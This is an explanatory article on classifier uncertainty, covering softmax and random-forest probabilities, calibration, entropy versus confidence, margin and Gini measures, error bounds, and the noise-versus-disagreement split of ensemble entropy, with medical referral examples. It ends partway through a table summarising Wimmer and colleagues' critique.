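# Entropy as a measure of classifier uncertainty, and the calibration of deep networks and random forests

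## Class probabilities, and where networks and forests get them

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as an X-ray image or a row of blood test results, to one of a fixed list of classes. Most classifiers give a probability for every class on the list. These probabilities sum to 1 and form the predictive distribution for that input. The largest is the classifier's confidence, and the class it belongs to is normally the label shown to the user. Deep neural networks and random forests are two of the most common kinds of classifier. Networks dominate work on images, sound and text, while forests are a standard choice for tabular data (rows and columns, as in a spreadsheet). The two compute their predictive distributions in very different ways.

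The probabilities matter because of how people use the label. In the German breast cancer screening programme, two radiologists independently read each woman's mammograms, most of which show no sign of cancer. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, studied software that works there by "decision referral". The software marks examinations that look clearly unsuspicious, and raises an alert if a radiologist passes as normal an examination that it rates as highly suspicious. It leaves the rest to the radiologists, who in this study also read the examinations marked normal. A bare label of "cancer" or "no cancer" could not support this sorting, which depends on how doubtful each case is.

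Other medical designs use an explicit cut-off. The thyroid ultrasound classifier in *Thyroid nodule and lymph node metastasis assessment from ultrasound images* can flag cases with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6 for special attention. The proposed workflow for *MultiRetNet*, a classifier for diabetic eye disease, sends a case to a more senior reviewer when its predictive entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are, indicates that the prediction is uncertain.

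A rule that Chow published in 1970 sets the cut-off for a simple case. Suppose a wrong label costs 1, a right label costs nothing, and referring the case to a doctor costs *c*. The expected cost of answering with the most probable class is then 1 minus the confidence, so referral is better whenever the confidence is below 1 − *c*. With two classes and a referral cost of 0.2, as in an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), the rule refers every case with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8. On either side of that range, the exact probability doesn't change the decision, so 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same one. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives the version for any number of classes, in which the cost of referral can differ from case to case.

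Chow's simple version treats all errors as equally bad, which is wrong for cancer. If missing a tumour were 50 times as bad as recalling a healthy woman, recall would be the better choice at any probability of cancer above 1 in 51, or about 2%. A woman with a 4% probability of cancer would then be recalled and a woman with a 1% probability would not, even though "no cancer" is the most probable class for both.

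This arithmetic only works if the probabilities agree with what happens, which is called calibration. *Probability calibration*, in the guide to the machine-learning library scikit-learn, says that about 80% of the cases given a probability near 0.8 should belong to the class. Similarly, about 80% of the labels with confidence near 0.8 should be correct. The classifier is overconfident if fewer are correct and underconfident if more are.

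Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Against reflexive recalibration*, illustrate the harm with a hypothetical heart attack model whose probabilities are all 20 times too low. A patient with a true risk of 40% would be told "2%" and forgo a treatment that would have helped. Dividing every risk by 20 leaves the order of the patients unchanged, so checking the ranking alone would not reveal the fault.

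Calibration is also a property of groups of cases, so a single outcome can't show whether a prediction of 80% was calibrated. A classifier that gave every woman the population's average cancer rate would be calibrated but useless for deciding whom to recall.

### From a network's scores to probabilities

A neural network passes an input through layers of simple arithmetic, controlled by adjustable numbers (the weights), and ends with one raw score per class. The scores can be negative or greater than 1, and they need not sum to anything in particular. The softmax function turns them into probabilities. For *K* classes with scores $z_1, \ldots, z_K$, the probability of class *j* is

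$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}}$$

In words, softmax raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score, which makes every number positive, and then divides by the total. Dive into Deep Learning's *Softmax Regression*, a chapter of an open textbook, works through an image classifier with three classes:

| Class | Score | Exponential of the score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.21 |
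| Chicken | 2.2 | 9.03 | 0.69 |
| Dog | 0.3 | 1.35 | 0.10 |

The label is "chicken" and the confidence is 0.69. Under Chow's rule with a referral penalty of 0.2, this image would go to a person.

Softmax keeps the order of the scores, and the probabilities depend only on the differences between them. Chicken's score is 1.2 higher than cat's, so chicken is $e^{1.2}$, or about 3.3, times as probable as cat. If every score fell by 10, to −9.0, −7.8 and −9.7, the probabilities would stay the same. One drawback is that the probabilities don't show when all the scores are low. An image that fits none of the classes, such as a photograph of a bicycle, still receives three probabilities that sum to 1.

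The weights start out random, and training adjusts them using examples with known labels. Those labels are classes, not probabilities: an image in the training set is simply a chicken. So training needs a way to grade a probability against a label, and the usual choice is the log loss, also called cross-entropy. Over *n* training examples it is

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i(y_i)$$

where $y_i$ is the true class of example *i* and $p_i(y_i)$ is the probability that the network gives to that class. If the image above really is a chicken, its loss is −ln 0.69, about 0.37. If it is a dog, the loss is −ln 0.10, about 2.30. (These values use natural logarithms; in bits they are 0.54 and 3.32.) The loss approaches zero as the probability of the true class approaches 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches 0, so a confident mistake is very expensive.

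Training lowers this loss in small steps. At each step an algorithm calculates how the loss would change if each score moved slightly. For softmax with log loss, this rate of change is the predicted probability minus the true value, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. For the chicken image that gives 0.21 for cat, −0.31 for chicken and 0.10 for dog. The algorithm moves each score in the opposite direction, raising the chicken score and lowering the other two in proportion to their predicted probabilities. If one step changed the scores by exactly these amounts, the probability of chicken would rise from 0.69 to about 0.78 and the loss would fall from 0.37 to about 0.25. In practice the algorithm changes the weights, which every image shares, so an adjustment that lowers the loss on one image can raise it on another.

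In theory, this procedure should produce sensible probabilities, because the expected loss is lowest when the network outputs the true probabilities. Dive into Deep Learning uses the example of a blurred picture of a garment that has a 60% chance of being a shirt and a 40% chance of being a T-shirt. On such pictures, a network that outputs (0.6, 0.4) has an expected loss of 0.67, compared with 0.98 for (0.9, 0.1) and 0.69 for (0.5, 0.5).

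However, the guarantee applies to the average over all the labels that such photos could have. A training set usually contains each photo once, with one label, and the loss is lowest when the network gives that label a probability of 1. Whether a trained network is calibrated therefore has to be measured.

### Leaves, trees and forests

A decision tree gets its probabilities by counting. At each step, it compares one feature of the input with a threshold, until the input reaches an end point, called a leaf. scikit-learn's *Decision Trees* shows a small tree that sorts iris flowers into three species. The tree assigns flowers with petals at most 0.80 cm wide to the first species, then separates the other two with a second comparison at 1.75 cm.

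To grow the tree, an algorithm tries the available features and thresholds and keeps the split that leaves the classes least mixed on the two sides, weighting each side by the number of training cases in it. It splits each side again in the same way until it meets a stopping rule or has nothing left to separate. For a new input, the tree's probability for a class is that class's share of the training cases in the leaf where the input lands. If a leaf holds 20 training cases and 17 of them are benign, every future input that lands there gets 0.85 for benign, however close it is to a threshold.

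A decision tree can be trained to minimise the same loss as a network. Some trees choose their splits by entropy, which measures how mixed the classes are, and scikit-learn's guide shows that this amounts to minimising the log loss on the training data. Both methods can also overfit by reducing this loss too far. A tree that keeps splitting until each leaf holds a single class has a training loss of zero, and all its probabilities are 0 or 1.

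A random forest combines many decision trees. *Random Forests* (Breiman, 2001) defined the method and mostly used 100 trees. Each tree grows on its own resample of the training data, drawn with replacement, so some cases appear several times and about a third do not appear at all. The algorithm chooses each split using only a small random selection of features. Both measures make the trees differ. A single deep tree tends to fit the noise in its own sample, but different trees fit different noise, so some of the errors cancel when the forest combines the trees.

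In Breiman's definition of a random forest, each tree casts one vote for a class, while the version in scikit-learn's *Ensembles* averages the trees' probabilities. Suppose three trees give "malignant" probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6. All three vote for malignant, so its share of the votes is 100%, but its average probability is 0.73. The two methods give the same result if every leaf holds a single class, because each tree's probability is then 0 or 1 and the average equals the share of votes.

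This procedure never fits the forest's final probabilities to the labels. It grows each tree independently and then averages their predictions, whereas training a network fits its softmax probabilities to the labels directly. It is hard to say from this difference alone which method should give better probabilities.

### Chance and ignorance

Even a perfectly calibrated probability doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. For example, thousands of tosses have shown that one coin lands heads half the time, while a second coin may be bent and has never been tossed. A reasonable forecaster would give 0.5 for heads on the next toss of either coin, although only the first estimate is based on observed tosses.

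The uncertainty about the first coin is aleatoric, meaning that it comes from chance in the outcome itself, and more tosses will not reduce it. The second coin also has epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge. If the second coin lands heads 80 times in its first 100 tosses, the forecast should move to about 0.8, while another 100 tosses of the first coin would barely shift its forecast. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes that the typical error of the estimate shrinks with the square root of the number of tosses, so halving the error takes four times as many tosses.

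Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, give a purer example of ignorance by asking whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili might again say 50%, but no chance is involved, and they could find the answer in a dictionary.

A decision tree treats the class probabilities as constant within a leaf, so estimating them there is the same problem as estimating a coin's bias from its tosses, as *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (2022) points out. A leaf with one training case is like a coin tossed once. The raw share for that case's class is 1, which amounts to complete certainty from a single observation. Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025) show in *Calibrated and uncertain?* that a forecaster who starts out regarding every possible bias as equally likely would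 instead estimate the probability as 2/3.

Shaker and Hüllermeier (2020), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Random Forests*, build the same caution into their trees by adding one imaginary case of each class to every leaf:

$$p(y) = \frac{n(y) + 1}{n + K}$$

Here *n* is the number of training cases in the leaf, *n*(*y*) is the number that belong to class *y*, and *K* is the number of classes. With two classes, the estimate for the leaf with 17 benign cases out of 20 falls from 0.85 to 0.82, while the estimate for the leaf with a single case falls from 1 to 0.67. A network has no leaves in which to count cases, and a softmax probability of 0.69 does not show how many similar training examples it is based on.

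The border between the two kinds of uncertainty is less firm than in the coin example. Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe two classes that overlap on one measurement but separate completely when a second is added, so what looked like chance was missing information. "Irreducible" uncertainty is therefore irreducible only with the features at hand. For example, a mammogram may leave a lump ambiguous when a biopsy would not.

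Hüllermeier and Waegeman acknowledge that the source of a classifier's uncertainty may not matter much if it has to answer every time, but the source does matter when the classifier can refer cases to a person. A predictive distribution of (0.5, 0.5) does not show whether a medical image is ambiguous or the case is merely rare in the training data. If the image is ambiguous, a radiologist may do no better than the software, and the useful step is another test. If the case is merely rare in the training data, an experienced radiologist may find it easy.

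Anyone who wants to base referrals on these numbers needs to know whether the classifier is wrong more often on the cases that the uncertainty measure marks as doubtful, and whether deep networks or random forests do better at this. The common view that networks are overconfident and forests are well calibrated is based largely on studies from 2005 to 2017, and Grefsrud and colleagues describe the evidence on networks as conflicting.

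## Entropy and other measures of how uncertain one prediction is

A predictive distribution has one probability per class, so ranking cases from clear to doubtful requires summarizing each distribution as a single number. The most common summary is predictive entropy, which applies a measure Claude Shannon introduced in 1948 in his theory of communication.

Entropy is defined using the surprise of a single outcome. An outcome with probability *p* has a surprise of −log₂ *p* bits. An outcome that is certain has no surprise, an outcome with probability 1/2 has 1 bit, and each further halving of the probability adds another bit. Because of the logarithm, the surprises of independent events add together. For example, two fair coins both land heads with probability 1/4, so that outcome has a surprise of 2 bits, 1 for each coin.

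The log loss that trains a network is the surprise of the true class, usually with natural logarithms instead of bits. Entropy needs no true class. It averages the surprise over all *K* classes, weighting each by its own probability:

$$H(p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log_2 p_k$$

A class with probability 0 adds nothing to the sum. For a random forest or another ensemble, *p* is the averaged distribution.

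The image with probabilities of 0.21 for cat, 0.69 for chicken and 0.10 for dog has an entropy of 0.47 + 0.37 + 0.33 = 1.17 bits. Dog adds almost as much as chicken, although it is only a seventh as probable, because it would be much more surprising.

Entropy can also be understood as the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify the class. If three classes have probabilities 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25, asking "is it the first class?" identifies the class half the time, and one more question identifies it otherwise. The average is 1.5 questions, and the entropy is 1.5 bits. When the probabilities are not all powers of 1/2, entropy is the average per case that the best questioning scheme approaches as it handles more cases together.

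The lowest entropy is 0, when one class has all the probability. The highest is log₂ *K*, when all the classes are equally probable. That is 1 bit for two classes, 1.58 for three, 3.32 for ten and 9.97 for a thousand. Some people divide by log₂ *K* to get a normalised entropy between 0 and 1, which for the chicken image is 0.74. But normalised values are hard to compare between problems with different numbers of classes. An even split between two classes has a normalised entropy of 1 if there are only two classes and 0.10 if there are a thousand.

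Entropy rises quickly as confidence first falls below 1.0, then more slowly. With two classes, a fall in confidence from 1.0 to 0.9 adds 0.47 bits, while a fall from 0.6 to 0.5 adds only 0.03. A cut-off of half the maximum entropy corresponds to a confidence of about 0.89, well above 0.75, the midpoint between 0.5 and 1.0.

### Confidence, margin, Gini and Rényi

The simplest alternative is 1 minus the confidence, which ignores how the remaining probability is spread. The margin is the largest probability minus the second largest, and here a small value means more doubt. The Gini index is

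$$G(p) = 1 - \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k^2$$

Gini impurity is the chance that two classes drawn independently from the predicted distribution differ. Many decision trees use it instead of entropy to choose their splits.

Rényi entropy is a whole family of measures, with one for each value of a number α, called the order:

$$H_\alpha(p) = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\log_2 \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k^{\alpha}$$

*Arimoto-Rényi Conditional Entropy and Bayesian M-ary Hypothesis Testing* (Sason and Verdú, 2017) lists the special cases. At order 0, the entropy depends only on how many classes have a probability above zero. The formula is undefined at order 1, but its values approach Shannon's entropy as the order approaches 1. As the order grows without limit, the entropy approaches −log₂ of the confidence. A higher order gives more weight to the most probable class. For the chicken image, the Rényi entropy falls from 1.58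 bits at order 0 to 1.17 at order 1, 0.92 at order 2 and 0.54 at infinite order.

Rényi entropy of order 2 equals −log₂(1 − *G*), where *G* is the Gini index, so it ranks cases in the same order as *G*. Rényi entropy of infinite order gives the same ranking as confidence.

The table gives the measures for five distributions over three classes.

| Distribution | 1 − confidence | Margin | Gini index | Entropy (bits) | Rényi entropy, order 2 (bits) |
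|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.19 | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| 0.69, 0.21, 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 1.17 | 0.92 |
| 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.37 | 1.18 |
| 0.50, 0.49, 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 1.07 | 1.03 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 | 1.58 | 1.58 |

### When the rankings agree, and when they reverse

With two classes, all these measures except Rényi entropy of order 0, which only counts classes, rank predictions identically. If one class has probability *p*, the other has 1 − *p*, so each measure depends only on how far *p* is from 0.5. A cut-off on one measure therefore has an exact equivalent on the others. For example, a confidence below 0.8 corresponds to an entropy above 0.72 bits, a Gini index above 0.32 and a margin below 0.6.

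The agreement between entropy and confidence holds for single predictions but can fail for averages over groups. Two predictions with confidence 0.9 each have an average entropy of 0.47 bits. Two predictions with confidence 1.0 and 0.8 have the same average confidence but an average entropy of 0.36 bits.

With three classes, entropy and confidence can rank two cases in opposite orders. Suppose a classifier gives one photo probabilities of 0.50 for cat, 0.49 for dog and 0.01 for chicken, and gives another 0.60 for chicken and 0.20 each for cat and dog. The first has 1.07 bits of entropy and the second has 1.37, so the second is more uncertain by that measure. But if the classifier is calibrated, labels with confidence 0.50 are wrong 50% of the time and labels with confidence 0.60 are wrong 40% of the time. A rule that refers the highest-entropy cases first, like the one proposed for MultiRetNet,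 would refer the second photo before the first, even though the first is more likely to be mislabeled.

The reason becomes clear when entropy is split into two questions: whether the top label is right and, if it is wrong, which other class is right. Write ε for 1 minus the confidence, *h*(ε) for the entropy of a two-way choice with probabilities ε and 1 − ε, and *r* for the probabilities of the other classes, rescaled to sum to 1. Then

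$$H(p) = h(\varepsilon) + \varepsilon\,H(r)$$

For the cat-or-dog photo, the first question (whether the label is right) contributes 1.00 bit of entropy. The second (which other class is right if the label is wrong) adds only 0.50 × 0.14 = 0.07 bits, because if the animal is not a cat it is almost certainly a dog. For the chicken photo, the first question contributes 0.97 bits and the second adds 0.40 × 1 = 0.40 bits, because the other two classes are equally likely if the label is wrong. The entropy from the second question is irrelevant to someone who only wants to know whether the label is right.

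The second part can grow much larger when there are many classes. With a thousand classes, a prediction with confidence 0.80 and the remaining probability spread evenly over the other classes has an entropy of 2.71 bits. An even split between two classes has an entropy of only 1 bit, even though it is more than twice as likely to be wrong.

The other measures don't all rank predictions the same way. The Gini index and entropy both rank the chicken photo with 0.60 as more uncertain than the cat-or-dog photo. But the Gini index and confidence rank the cat-or-dog photo as more uncertain than the earlier chicken image with 0.69, and entropy does not. Confidence and margin can also give different rankings. A distribution of (0.40, 0.30, 0.30) has a higher chance of error than (0.50, 0.49, 0.01), but a wider margin.

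### What entropy implies about error

Entropy limits the chance of error but doesn't determine it. The standard results concern the true class probabilities for each input. The entropy of these probabilities, averaged over all inputs, is the conditional entropy, *H*(*Y*|*X*), where *X* is the input and *Y* its class. It measures the average uncertainty about the class that remains for someone who has seen the input and knows the true probabilities.

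Fano's inequality gives a lower limit on error. If a classifier is wrong on a share ε of inputs, then

$$H(Y|X) \le h(\varepsilon) + \varepsilon \log_2(K-1)$$

This limit follows from the same two questions. Learning whether the label is right gives at most *h*(ε) bits on average. When it is wrong, *K* − 1 classes remain, with entropy at most log₂(*K* − 1). The proof in *Quantum information theory* covers any guess that depends only on the input, so no classifier can get below the limit, however well it is trained.

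The Hellman-Raviv bound gives an upper limit, but only for a classifier that always picks the class with the highest true probability. Its error rate ε* satisfies

$$\varepsilon^* \le \tfrac{1}{2} H(Y|X)$$

with the entropy in bits. Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, first prove this for two classes. There the chance of error is the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*, which plots as two straight lines meeting at a peak of 0.5. Half the entropy is a curve that touches the same peak and the same two end points and arches above the lines everywhere else.

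They extend the result one class at a time, by merging the most probable class with another. For example, merging the first two classes of (0.60, 0.20, 0.20) gives (0.80, 0.20), where the chance of error is 0.20 and half the entropy is 0.36. Separating them again adds 0.20 to the chance of error and 0.32 to half the entropy. The bound holds for both steps, so it holds for the total, where the chance of error is 0.40 and half the entropy is 0.69.

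The bound's name gives Hellman and Raviv slightly too much credit. They noted that a proof for more than two classes already existed. According to *A New Approach of Deriving Bounds between Entropy and Error* (2013), Kovalevskij derived an upper bound in 1965 and Chu and Chueh another in 1966, and there is no settled view on who was first.

Suppose a scan leaves an average of half a bit of entropy about whether a lump is malignant. Fano's inequality then implies that no person or machine judging from the scan alone can have an error rate below 11%. By the Hellman-Raviv bound, the best possible reader would be wrong at most 25% of the time, though a poor reader could be wrong more often.

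The gap between the limits widens with the number of classes. With an average of 1 bit, the upper limit is always 50%. The lower limit is also 50% with two classes, but it falls to 23% with three, 14% with ten and 6.5% with a thousand. At 2 bits the Hellman-Raviv bound is 100%, so it doesn't restrict the error rate. Sason and Verdú give another bound, 1 − 2^(−*H*), which is tighter above 1 bit. At 2 bits it is 75%, the error rate when four classes are equally likely.

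The limits also apply to a single distribution. With three classes, an entropy of 1.07 bits allows a chance of error between about 25% and 52%, and 1.37 bits allows one between 40% and 61%. Because these ranges overlap, the prediction with higher entropy can have the lower chance of error. The cat-or-dog photo, with 1.07 bits, has a 50% chance of error, close to the top of its range, while the chicken photo, with 1.37 bits, has a 40% chance, at the bottom of its range.

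The Gini index limits the chance of error to a narrower range in both cases. Sason and Verdú cite a result by Cover and Hart that the best classifier's error rate is at most the average Gini index, along with a matching lower limit. For these two photos, the limits put the chance of error at 34% to 51% and 40% to 56%. Confidence gives an exact value instead of a range, since the chance of error is 1 minus the highest true probability.

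All of this depends on the true probabilities, which Hellman and Raviv assume are known. A model only estimates them. Suppose a network gives (0.99, 0.005, 0.005) for every input in a large group, and 20% of its predicted labels are wrong. The entropy of each prediction is 0.09 bits, and half of that would suggest an error rate of at most 4.5%. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem applies to the entropy of the true class probabilities, not the network's estimates.

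Dividing the chicken image's raw scores by 10 before the softmax raises its entropy from 1.17 to 1.58 bits, almost the maximum, while multiplying them by 10 lowers it to about 0.0001 bits. The predicted label is still "chicken" in both cases. Doing this to every input would move the average entropy across most of its range without changing the error rate. So low predictive entropy is evidence of a low error rate only to the extent that the probabilities are accurate.

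### Matching the measure to the decision

*Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2025) connects the measures to the purposes they serve. Each of the three main measures is an expected loss, calculated as if the predicted probabilities were true. Entropy is the expected log loss. One minus the confidence is the expected zero-one loss, where a wrong label counts as 1 and a right one as 0.

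The Gini index is the expected Brier score. The Brier score is the sum of the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the true values (1 for the correct class, 0 for the rest). For (0.60, 0.20, 0.20) it is 0.24 if the first class is correct and 1.04 otherwise. The average weighted by the predicted probabilities is 0.6 × 0.24 + 0.4 × 1.04 = 0.56, the same as the Gini index in the table.

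Hofman and colleagues then prove that one should set aside the cases with the highest expected loss first to keep the loss on the remaining cases low. The uncertainty measure should therefore match the loss the user cares about. If the aim is to catch wrong labels, the measure should be confidence, as in Chow's rule. Entropy would be the right choice for a user who relies on the whole predicted distribution and whose loss is the log loss.

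The choice of measure often makes little practical difference. In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) found the three measures nearly interchangeable for setting aside risky images. In *On the performance of uncertainty estimation methods*, Cattelan and Silva found only a slight advantage for confidence over entropy in single networks. Such agreement is to be expected if a classifier's uncertainty is nearly always between two classes, because the measures then rank its predictions in almost the same order.

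None of the measures depends on what the classes are. Suppose a classifier gives a scan probabilities of 0.50 for a harmless cyst, 0.49 for a harmless nodule and 0.01 for cancer. Swapping the last two raises the probability of cancer from 0.01 to 0.49 but leaves every measure in the table the same. The decision then has to be based on expected losses, as with the recall of women for possible breast cancer.

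The margin shows how easily the label could change. In the cat-or-dog photo, moving 0.005 of probability from cat to dog would produce a tie, so a slightly different training run might well have given the other label. For the chicken photo with 0.60, a tie would require a shift of 0.20.

Entropy is most clearly useful for deciding which examples to label next. When labels are expensive, as when a specialist has to read each scan, it makes sense to label the most informative examples. According to the classifier's own probabilities, learning an input's true class provides, on average, an amount of information exactly equal to the prediction's entropy. That is 1.37 bits for the chicken photo and 1.07 for the cat-or-dog photo, so entropy's ranking is the relevant one for this purpose.

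*Is margin all you need?* (2022) compared ways of choosing examples to label across many tabular datasets, and choosing those with the smallest margin matched or beat the alternatives on almost all of them. In the *probly* benchmark, on synthetic tabular data with five classes, a network that chose by margin had an average accuracy of 89.0% over the rounds of labelling, compared with 87.5% for random choice and 85.7% for an ensemble that chose by entropy. On small photographs in ten classes, the ensemble did better than the margin method, by 84.3% to 81.5%, though ensembles tend to be more accurate than single networks anyway.

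One likely reason is that the benchmark measures accuracy, which improves only when predicted labels change, and they change most easily where the margin is small. Another is that entropy also includes aleatoric uncertainty, which more labelled data can't reduce. The blurred garment with a 60% chance of being a shirt has 0.97 bits of entropy, however many such pictures the network has trained on.

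## Splitting the entropy of an ensemble into noise and disagreement

An ensemble gives some evidence on whether an image is ambiguous or merely unfamiliar, because its members can disagree. If ten networks all give a garment a 60% chance of being a shirt, it probably looks like both a shirt and a T-shirt. If six give "shirt" a probability of 1 and the other four give it 0, the average is still 60%, but the networks have learned different rules. More training data might settle which is right.

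An ensemble's predictive entropy can be divided into two parts. The expected entropy, which is the average of the members' entropies, is used to measure noise (aleatoric uncertainty). The remainder is the mutual information, which measures how much the members disagree and is used to measure lack of knowledge (epistemic uncertainty). As Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) recount in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Houlsby and colleagues proposed this split in 2011 to choose which examples to label. It later became the standard way to measure the two kinds of uncertainty.

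### The calculation

Suppose an ensemble has *M* members, and member *m* gives class *k* the probability $p_k^{(m)}$. The first step is to average the members' probabilities for each class:

$$\bar p_k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_k^{(m)}$$

The entropy of these averages, $H(\bar p)$, is the predictive entropy. The average of the members' individual entropies is the expected entropy. The mutual information is the predictive entropy minus the expected entropy.

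The remainder has a meaning of its own. Imagine picking a member at random and drawing a class from its probabilities. The predictive entropy is the average surprise at that class for someone who knows only the averaged probabilities:

$$H(\bar p) = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k^{(m)} \log_2 \bar p_k$$

The expected entropy is the average surprise for someone who also knows which member was picked, so it has $p_k^{(m)}$ inside the logarithm instead of $\bar p_k$. Subtracting one from the other gives the identity

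$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p^{(m)}) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k^{(m)} \log_2 \frac{p_k^{(m)}}{\bar p_k}$$

The last term is the mutual information. For each member, the inner sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far that member's distribution is from the average. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are the same.

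This quantity is called "mutual information" because it is also the average number of bits we learn about which member was picked from seeing the drawn class. If all the members agree, we learn nothing. Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, note that mutual information can't exceed the smaller of log₂ *K* and log₂ *M*, so two members can never disagree by more than 1 bit, however many classes there are.

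If two members give (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), their average is (0.5, 0.5), which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each member has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the expected entropy is 0.47 bits and the mutual information is 0.53 bits. If both members give (0.5, 0.5) instead, the total is still 1 bit, but all of it is expected entropy.

Most real cases are less extreme. The three trees that gave "malignant" probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6 have entropies of 0.469, 0.881 and 0.971 bits, which average 0.774. The average of their probabilities, 0.733, has an entropy of 0.837 bits, so disagreement accounts for only 0.063 bits.

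### Why averaging lowers confidence

The entropy of the averaged prediction is never below the average of the members' entropies, because mutual information is never negative. With two classes, this can be seen by plotting entropy against probability, which gives an arch. A straight line between two points on the arch runs below it. The average of two members' entropies is the height of that line's midpoint, and the entropy of their averaged prediction is the height of the arch directly above.

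Similarly, an ensemble's confidence is at most the average confidence of its members, because no member can give the ensemble's chosen class more than that member's own highest probability. Wu and Gales (2021) show in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* that an ensemble of calibrated members is therefore underconfident when it is more accurate than its members, as ensembles usually are. For example, if the members' average confidence and accuracy are both 70%, the ensemble's average confidence is at most 70%. If the ensemble is right 78% of the time, it is underconfident by at least 8 percentage points.

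Averaging has this effect because it doesn't add up the evidence. Suppose malignant and benign lumps are equally common, and two calibrated members rely on independent features of a scan. If each gives "malignant" a probability of 0.8, each feature favours it by 4 to 1. Together they favour it by 16 to 1, which gives a probability of 0.94, but the average of the members' probabilities is still 0.8.

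Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, prove a more exact result for two classes. They score a classifier by taking the squared error of its probabilities and subtracting the squared error it would have if those probabilities were correct. The score is zero for a calibrated classifier and negative for one that is underconfident overall. Averaging two members' probabilities gives a score lower than the mean of their separate scores by half the average squared difference between their probabilities. So if two calibrated members ever give different probabilities, their average must be underconfident.

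Their experiment on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, shows the size of the effect. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of predictions. They calibrated networks with temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw scores by one number fitted on held-out data.

| Classifier | Accuracy (%) | ECE (percentage points) |
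|---|---|---|
| Single networks | 70.8 | 9.8 |
| Ensemble of these networks | 78.4 | 5.9 |
| Single networks, each calibrated | 70.8 | 2.1 |
| Ensemble of the calibrated networks | 78.4 | 13.2 |
| Ensemble calibrated after averaging | 78.4 | 3.4 |

The uncalibrated networks were overconfident, and averaging their predictions partly corrected this. When each network was already nearly calibrated, averaging made the ensemble severely underconfident. Rahaman and Thiery attribute the belief that ensembles are inherently well calibrated to studies that averaged uncalibrated networks. They recommend averaging first and calibrating afterwards.

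Wu and Gales also found that ensembles of calibrated members were underconfident on CIFAR-100. Fitting a single temperature after averaging the members' predictions reduced the ECE of one ensemble from 3.2 to 1.8 percentage points. Fitting six temperatures, one for each of six ranges of confidence, reduced it to 1.2.

Averaging preserves the overall class frequencies, so if each member's average probability of cancer matches the cancer rate, the ensemble's does too. The ensemble is underconfident in that its probabilities differ too little from one case to another.

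### How the leaves of a forest change the split

In a random forest, the division between noise and disagreement depends heavily on how the trees turn their leaves into probabilities. Suppose 100 trees vote 70 to 30, and all their leaves are pure, meaning that each holds training cases of only one class. Each tree gives a probability of 0 or 1, so its entropy is zero. The forest's total entropy of 0.88 bits then counts entirely as disagreement, even if the classes overlap and no amount of data could separate them.

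Shaker and Hüllermeier add imaginary cases to every leaf, which is known as the Laplace correction, and this changes the split almost completely. With one real case per leaf, each tree's confidence is 2/3, so the forest's average becomes 0.57 and its entropy 0.99 bits, of which only 0.07 is disagreement. The table shows the same 70 to 30 vote with different numbers of cases in each pure leaf.

| Pure leaves | Each tree's confidence | Predictive entropy (bits) | Expected entropy (bits) | Mutual information (bits) |
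|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 case, corrected | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.07 |
| 5 cases, corrected | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| 30 cases, corrected | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Any number, uncorrected | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0 | 0.88 |

The first row fits the usual interpretation poorly. One case per leaf is very little evidence, so most of the uncertainty should be epistemic, but 93% of the entropy counts as noise. The correction makes each tree's probability less extreme because data are scarce, and the split can't distinguish this effect from real randomness in the outcome.

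Tree depth also affects the expected entropy, since shallower trees have larger and more mixed leaves. On synthetic tabular data, Wimmer and colleagues found that a forest's expected entropy fell considerably as they allowed deeper trees, while its accuracy stayed fairly stable and the mutual information barely changed. The data were equally noisy throughout, so the apparent fall in noise came from the change in depth.

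### The critique by Wimmer and colleagues

Wimmer and colleagues list six properties that seem natural for measures of noise and ignorance, and check whether the entropy measures have them. The properties concern a distribution of possible predictions, which an ensemble approximates with a few members.

| Required property | Entropy measures |
|---|---|
| No measure is ever negative | Satisfied |
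| Epistemic uncertainty is zero if all members agree | Satisfied |
| Epistemic and total uncertainty are highest under complete ignorance | Mutual information violates it |
| Epistemic and total uncertainty rise if the members spread out around the same average | Predictive entropy stays the same; the claim about mutual information is discussed below |
| Aleatoric and total uncertainty rise if the members all shift towards an even split between classes | No violation reported |
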